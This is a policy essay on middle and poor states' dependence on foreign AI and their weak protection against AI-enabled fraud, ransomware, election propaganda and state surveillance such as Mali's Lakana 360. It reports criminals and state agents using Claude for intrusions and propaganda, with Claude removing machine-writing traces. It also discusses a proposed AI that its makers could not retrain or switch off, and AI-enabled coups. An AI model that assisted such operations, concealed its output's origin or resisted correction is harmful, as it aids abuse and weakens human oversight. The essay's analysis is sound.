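Leicht wants middle powers to move closer to American AI, and accepts that this means deep dependence. *Forethought* recommends supporting American foreign policy while keeping the option of turning to China. Alignment with the United States helped South Korea to industrialise, but that was during the Cold War, when Washington wanted strong allies. It has no comparable reason to enrich Malawi.

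A poor state that commits to one supplier gives up the threat to leave, which may be most of its leverage. It will usually do better to buy from both the United States and China and run its essential services on models it can replace. Countries under American restrictions have less choice and may have to rely on Chinese technology.

#### Protection of home suppliers

Governments could also require firms to use home-grown AI. Leicht thinks this would trap a middle power. If German carmakers had to use weaker AI than their foreign rivals, their cars would become uncompetitive, and the government would have to protect the carmakers too. The protected part of the economy would keep growing, and rejoining the world market would become more expensive each year.

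A poor country has no leading AI company to protect, so the main temptation for its government is to spend scarce money on a national model and then force ministries to use it. Adapting an open-weight model to local languages is much cheaper and leaves firms free to choose something better. Leicht objects to rules that force firms to buy the local product, but also recommends having a fallback.

#### An AI that refuses to attack

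*Forethought* adds a last resort that could protect states with no leverage. Middle powers would press for the most powerful AI to be built so that it refuses to help any government attack other countries or violate their sovereignty. Such a rule could cover Malawi as easily as Britain, and the United States would give up little by accepting it if it did not want to conquer other countries.

The refusal would also be extremely hard to make binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would give the AI permanent political and military power. Other states would have no reliable way to check that this had happened. *Forethought* therefore suggests starting with smaller demands, such as publishing the instructions that govern military AI and requiring it to obey international law. The refusal would also apply only to attacks by states,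 so it would not protect people from criminals.

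## States that cannot protect their citizens from AI-enabled harm

The last of the six claims about AI is that states with neither leading AI nor leverage can't protect their citizens from people who use AI to harm them, or from the companies and governments that control AI. A state can fail at this even if it doesn't depend on AI. For example, a thief can use AI to steal records from a tax office that has never used it.

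Protective capacity is a state's practical ability to prevent, detect, stop and repair harm to the people it governs. For example, a thief might trick a phone company into moving a woman's number to a new SIM card and then empty her mobile-money account. Better identity checks might prevent this. After a theft, she has to report it, the police have to trace the money, and a bank has to freeze it before the thief withdraws it.

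As an invented example, suppose victims report 40% of thefts, the police trace half of those, and banks freeze the money in time in a tenth of the traced cases. Victims then get their money back in only 2% of thefts. If the police traced every reported theft, that figure would rise to 4%. If banks instead froze the money in time in half of the traced cases, it would rise to 10%. In practice, African banks often need a court order to freeze an account, which can take weeks or months, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026).

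### What a state loses when it cannot protect

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), published just after the English Civil War, that people owe a ruler obedience because the ruler keeps them safe. The duty lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" to protect them. This is too strong if taken literally, since nobody renounces a government over a stolen phone wallet, but people do withdraw in smaller ways. They keep their savings in cash, avoid tax, refuse to give the state their fingerprints, or pay a local strongman for safety. The state then has less money and information to deal with the next crime.

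Robert Jackson's *Quasi-States* (1990) explains how a state can survive for decades without being able to protect its citizens. Jackson distinguished negative sovereignty, the legal right to non-interference, from positive sovereignty, the officials, courts and revenue a government needs to govern. He used the term quasi-states for the many former colonies that gained the legal right at independence without the means to govern. In earlier centuries a stronger neighbour might have conquered them, but after 1945 other states kept recognising them. Critics object that Jackson judges African states by an idealised European standard and understates how much outsiders have weakened them.

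Under Jackson's distinction, such a state keeps its seat at the UN, and its government can still borrow, sign mining contracts and buy surveillance software in the name of people it doesn't protect. International recognition helps less against hackers than against armies, because hackers don't have to cross a border.

### Why the harm can arrive first

A poor country needs electricity, digital records and trained staff to gain much from AI, but someone abroad can use AI to attack it even if it lacks all three. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator, probably working for the Russian state, who broke into a North African government's technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Most of the operator's other targets were in Ukraine and Europe.

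The operator used Claude at every stage, from finding targets to sorting the stolen data. Less experienced people can now attempt similar attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China's Hunan province, who used groups of AI agents to target about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

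Defence against AI-enabled harm requires staff on site. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes at least 8.4 full-time staff working 40-hour weeks, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. Many African cybercrime units have fewer than ten people. In INTERPOL's survey of 36 African countries, 94% lacked enough digital forensic tools, 78% cited inadequate budgets, vehicles or specialist staff, and 72% said agencies exchanged data slowly. In an earlier INTERPOL survey (2025), 90% of African countries said their police or prosecutors needed "significant improvement".

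The shortage extends beyond Africa. OCCRP's *Interpol Warns Cybercrime Is Surging Across Asia and South Pacific* (2026) reports that many police forces in the region lack forensic tools and training, which leaves developing countries and small islands especially exposed. Leicht adds that AI-written filings, legal challenges and fake public messages could overwhelm the ordinary administration of a government without good AI.

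### Fraud

People probably misunderstand the most quoted figure on AI and crime in Africa. In August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes there. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) and the South African Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) both repeated the figure.

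The 55% figure adds together two survey answers, 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". Those words describe how often a respondent sees AI used, so the percentages make little sense as shares of cases. They also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 out of 36 is 47% and 3 out of 36 is 8%. INTERPOL's survey therefore most likely found that 20 countries saw criminals use AI at least occasionally, three of them frequently. AI's share of all cases could be much lower than 55%, or higher.

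INTERPOL also reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and victims from 35,000 to 87,000, mainly because of AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. But The Citizen's *Interpol warns of Africa cybercrime surge, SA also affected* reports that a single police operation in 2024, Serengeti, broke up networks responsible for about $193 million in losses and 35,000 victims, almost exactly INTERPOL's figures for the whole continent that year. The increase may therefore reflect police uncovering more crime in 2025, whether or not crime itself rose. INTERPOL puts the total damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, about ten times the reported losses.

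Much of the fraud needs no AI. In Kenya, criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets, or about $31 a card. They often got the cards just by phoning a telecoms company and sounding confident. AI played a clearer role in Uganda, where a fake video of a well-known public figure promoted an investment scheme that cost victims more than $2 million. Criminals also use AI to build "synthetic identities", which combine a real person's stolen details with invented ones and can pass the checks for a bank account or loan.

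### Attacks on public services

In August 2025 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at the main ports. The delay cost an estimated $18 million in storage fees. A suspected attack in January corrupted data at the South African Weather Service and disrupted services for aircraft and ships. Uganda's electricity transmission company had a suspected ransomware attack but restored its systems from backups.

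INTERPOL calls AI the "core operational driver" of African cybercrime in 2025, but gives no evidence that AI played a part in any of these three attacks. It acknowledges that PromptLock, one of its main examples of AI-driven ransomware, was an academic experiment. Attackers often used simple weaknesses. Namibia's national telecoms company exposed about 500,000 records in December 2024 because it had left an administrative page open to the internet.

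Anthropic has better evidence of AI's role because it can see how attackers used its models. But it describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse, and it can report only what it caught on its own service. The theft from the North African authority therefore shows that AI-assisted attacks on poorer countries happen, but not how common they are.

### Fake media and elections

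The Institute for Security Studies, summarising Anthropic's findings, describes a campaign ahead of Kenya's 2027 elections that used Claude to write tweets in batches of 50. The tweets were meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans, and some claimed that the opposition was "breaking apart". In the Central African Republic, a network of fake radio stations published AI-written material. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, investigators found 318 AI-written articles on several fake news sites.

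Fake grassroots campaigns had appeared in earlier Kenyan elections, and the Russian mercenary company Wagner had already paid local people in the Central African Republic to write propaganda. AI saves such campaigns little money in poor countries. At two hours per article and $2 an hour, paying people to write 318 articles costs about $1,300, which any foreign government can afford.

Secrecy may matter more, because hired writers can quit or talk to journalists, as one former propagandist in the Central African Republic did, and a campaign that uses AI needs fewer of them. Claude also removed formatting that might have revealed that the text was machine-written. None of this shows how many people read the posts or changed their vote, so the harm to elections is plausible but unmeasured.

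### Seizing and keeping power

Rulers who take or hold power by force need soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and those people sometimes refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by letting a small group replace these people with machines that obey. No country has yet had such a coup. Mali's army relied on human soldiers when it took power in 2020 and again in 2021.

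Mali shows how AI can help a government keep power. Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako who appeared to work with state intelligence had used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The Next Web reports that it monitored about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's networks, and the Institute for Security Studies reports that it profiled opposition figures.

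The operators already held the data, and AI supplied the labour to review it. If an analyst could check 20 SIM cards a day for 250 days a year, checking 25 million once would take 5,000 analysts a full year. Mali could never have hired that many. Axios reports a similar change in China, where one religious affairs intelligence office with an AI assistant now does work that once needed many teams.

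A platform like this makes a state stronger without making it better able to protect its citizens, because the people it watches are the ones who need protection. Hobbes thought that even a harsh ruler was better than none. John Locke answered a generation later that people gain nothing by escaping harm from one another if they submit to a ruler who can do them greater harm.

Foreign suppliers can contribute to the harm. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, though Huawei denied this. In Mali, the American supplier disrupted the operation, so the opposition depended for its protection on a foreign company it had no way to hold to account.

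### Who got the best defensive AI

Anthropic trained a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Leicht calls the model Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls it Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came out in June.

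Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all of them American. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's cloud computing, while Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple design chips or devices. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security and networking products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Leicht says the first list had no company or government from outside the United States. That is true of the eleven named partners but can't be checked for the rest.

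Access widened over the year, with an interruption in June when the US government's order made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named American partners and more than 40 others |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations, after the order |
| August | More defenders, through security companies and a vetting programme |
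| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting, at one of three levels of access |
| November | Vetted organisations, with the newer Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic has not published a list of the countries that joined on 2 June. IDM, a trade publication, gives a *Financial Times* list of 14, including Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. India is the only country on it below the World Bank's high-income line, and none are in Africa or Latin America. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) mentions NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the organisations that joined.

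By autumn, vetting and skill had replaced nationality as the main barriers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is open to customers on ordinary paid plans, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words), down from $25 for the first model. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of free credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a program offering up to $15 million to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. California and Texas were the first to join, although Malawi's government has far less to spend on security than California's.

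Countries outside the project still benefited from it. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it for everyone. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A clinic in Lilongwe that runs the same software as a bank in New York benefits from the same fixes if somebody installs them.

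Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. Suppose they once needed 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and AI cuts this to two. A bank that installs fixes within five days used to be safe and is now exposed for three days. A ministry that takes 60 days was exposed for 30 and is now exposed for 58. Faster discovery can therefore leave slow organisations worse off, at least for a time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

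### Buying protection

A government that can't protect its people on its own can pay a company to do it. This is quick, and it may be the only way for a small state to get experts. But the company learns a great deal about the country's weak points, and the state can lose the service if it can't pay or if the supplier's government intervenes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how the June order frustrated security firms of the kind a poor state would hire.

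Neighbours can share the cost. If a team of ten that monitors networks around the clock costs $200,000 a year in wages, ten countries could each pay $20,000. Police already work together across borders. Serengeti 2.0, an operation by 18 African countries and Britain in mid-2025, led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million, about a fifth of the losses INTERPOL recorded that year. Some African leaders have called for a continental version of NATO's promise of collective defence. allAfrica's analysis instead recommends regular joint exercises in which police, banks and phone companies practise responding to an attack on, say, a regional power grid. The exercises are better value, because a promise to retaliate would do little against a fraud gang nobody can find.

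### The protection of a stronger state

Two attacks on Costa Rica in 2022, before criminals had ChatGPT, show what help from a stronger state can look like. In April, Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into the finance ministry. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and traders went back to paper. When the government refused to pay $10 million, the gang doubled its demand and urged Costa Ricans to protest until their leaders paid. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May. Weeks later another gang attacked the public health service, and doctors lost access to patients' records.

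The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all helped. Washington offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders, and in 2023 it promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, including a national centre to watch for attacks. In August 2023 Chaves's government barred suppliers based in countries outside the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, from its 5G phone networks. China is not a member, so the rule excluded Huawei, as Washington wanted. Costa Rica ended up much closer to American policy on Chinese technology. Nobody has shown that the aid depended on the 5G decision, and after two such attacks the country had its own reasons to worry about its networks.

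In July 2022 hackers working for Iran attacked the Albanian government's network, which they had been inside for about 14 months. In response, the government took down the website through which Albanians used most public services. Microsoft investigated for the government, with help from the FBI. Albania broke off relations with Iran in September, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. American military specialists later spent months searching Albanian networks for intruders. Prime Minister Edi Rama considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause but decided against it.

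Iran's quarrel with Albania was over the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that Albania had taken in at Washington's request. Albania was therefore a target partly because it had done its protector a favour. The help Albania received didn't end the attacks. Within days of its break with Iran, hackers hit the system its police use at the border, and in late 2023 the same hackers attacked its parliament.

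Costa Rica was a long-standing friend of the United States and Albania is a NATO ally, but Mali or South Sudan could expect much less American help after an attack. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, so even friendly countries may be offered less money next time.

### Control at home, or no protection

Some governments respond by controlling their own people more tightly. Tanzania blocked the social network X in May 2025 after hackers took over government accounts before an election. The block did not secure the accounts, and it cut off Tanzanians who had no part in the hacking.

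Other controls do protect people. Nigeria required everyone to link their SIM card to a national identity number, and INTERPOL credits the rule with reducing fraud significantly in 2024. Criminals then moved to countries with weaker checks, such as Cameroon and Mali. Tanzania reported 19% fewer mobile fraud attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly. But police can use a SIM register to identify journalists as well as thieves. Whether it protects people depends on whether courts can refuse police requests for the data, and a government like Mali's has little reason to allow that.

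The remaining option is to leave people exposed, which states usually do through inaction rather than by choice. In INTERPOL's survey, 66% of agencies reported that ransomware victims could not recover their files. People who lose their savings to cybercrime may give up mobile money and return to cash, which would undo one of the few cases in which poor countries have leapfrogged richer ones.

### Does AI make defence cheaper too?

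AI supplies scarce expertise, so it ought to help weak defenders more than strong ones. In INTERPOL's survey, 92% of agencies named a lack of technical skill as the main obstacle to using AI tools. If one consultant with Claude could build a system to monitor 25 million SIM cards, one engineer could presumably build one that detects fraud on the same networks for about the same money.

AI will probably help these states detect attacks, but it will do less for the rest of their capacity to protect citizens. Software that flags a theft within seconds achieves little if the bank needs a court order to freeze the account. Most of the flaws attackers use in Africa are old and well known, so an AI that finds new ones doesn't solve the main problem. AI can write a fix or guide a technician through installing it, but someone needs the authority and budget to replace a ministry's outdated routers.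 Attackers also improve, so a country that falls a year behind them becomes less safe even if its own tools are better than before.

### Do poor countries offer fewer targets?

South Africa, the continent's most connected large economy, accounted for 92% of African ransomware detections in 2025, according to the security company TrendAI. Countries with few digital systems have little to hack, but a security company can also detect attacks only where it has sensors, and richer customers buy more of them. In data from another company, Fortinet, Angola had 38% of African cases of computers secretly controlled by criminals, Cameroon had 24% and South Africa only 9%. INTERPOL also thinks that Central Africa's low ransomware figures reflect missing reports.

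Having few digital systems to attack also protects a country less than it used to. About 45 African governments now run digital public services, according to the African Union's development agency. Small countries often keep their data in one place, so a single break-in can affect a large part of the population. The Namibian telecoms company lost about 500,000 records in a country of three million people. A country can avoid these attacks by staying offline, but it then gives up the tutors, medical advice and payment systems that AI could bring.

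### Do safeguards in the models protect everyone?

AI companies monitor for misuse and train their models to refuse harmful requests, and these safeguards protect people across borders at no cost to poor countries. When a scammer's AI refuses to help target a woman in Malawi, she benefits even if her own government cannot protect her. Anthropic found no cyberattacks carried out with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026.

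The protection that AI companies provide has gaps. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used its less powerful models, which also had safeguards. The company's cases of state surveillance ran from January to July, so detection was not always quick. Criminals can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company monitors its use and anyone with the right skills can remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Running models locally protects a poor ministry's access to AI when a foreign government cuts off supply, but it also protects a fraud gang's access.

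Companies also set their rules mainly with their own governments in mind. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance covered surveillance of Americans. People in Mali cannot vote in the United States and take no part in such negotiations, though Anthropic did act against the system used to watch them.

The safeguards also protect people only while every company with a dangerous model has them. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Few African police forces could add many trained investigators in that time.
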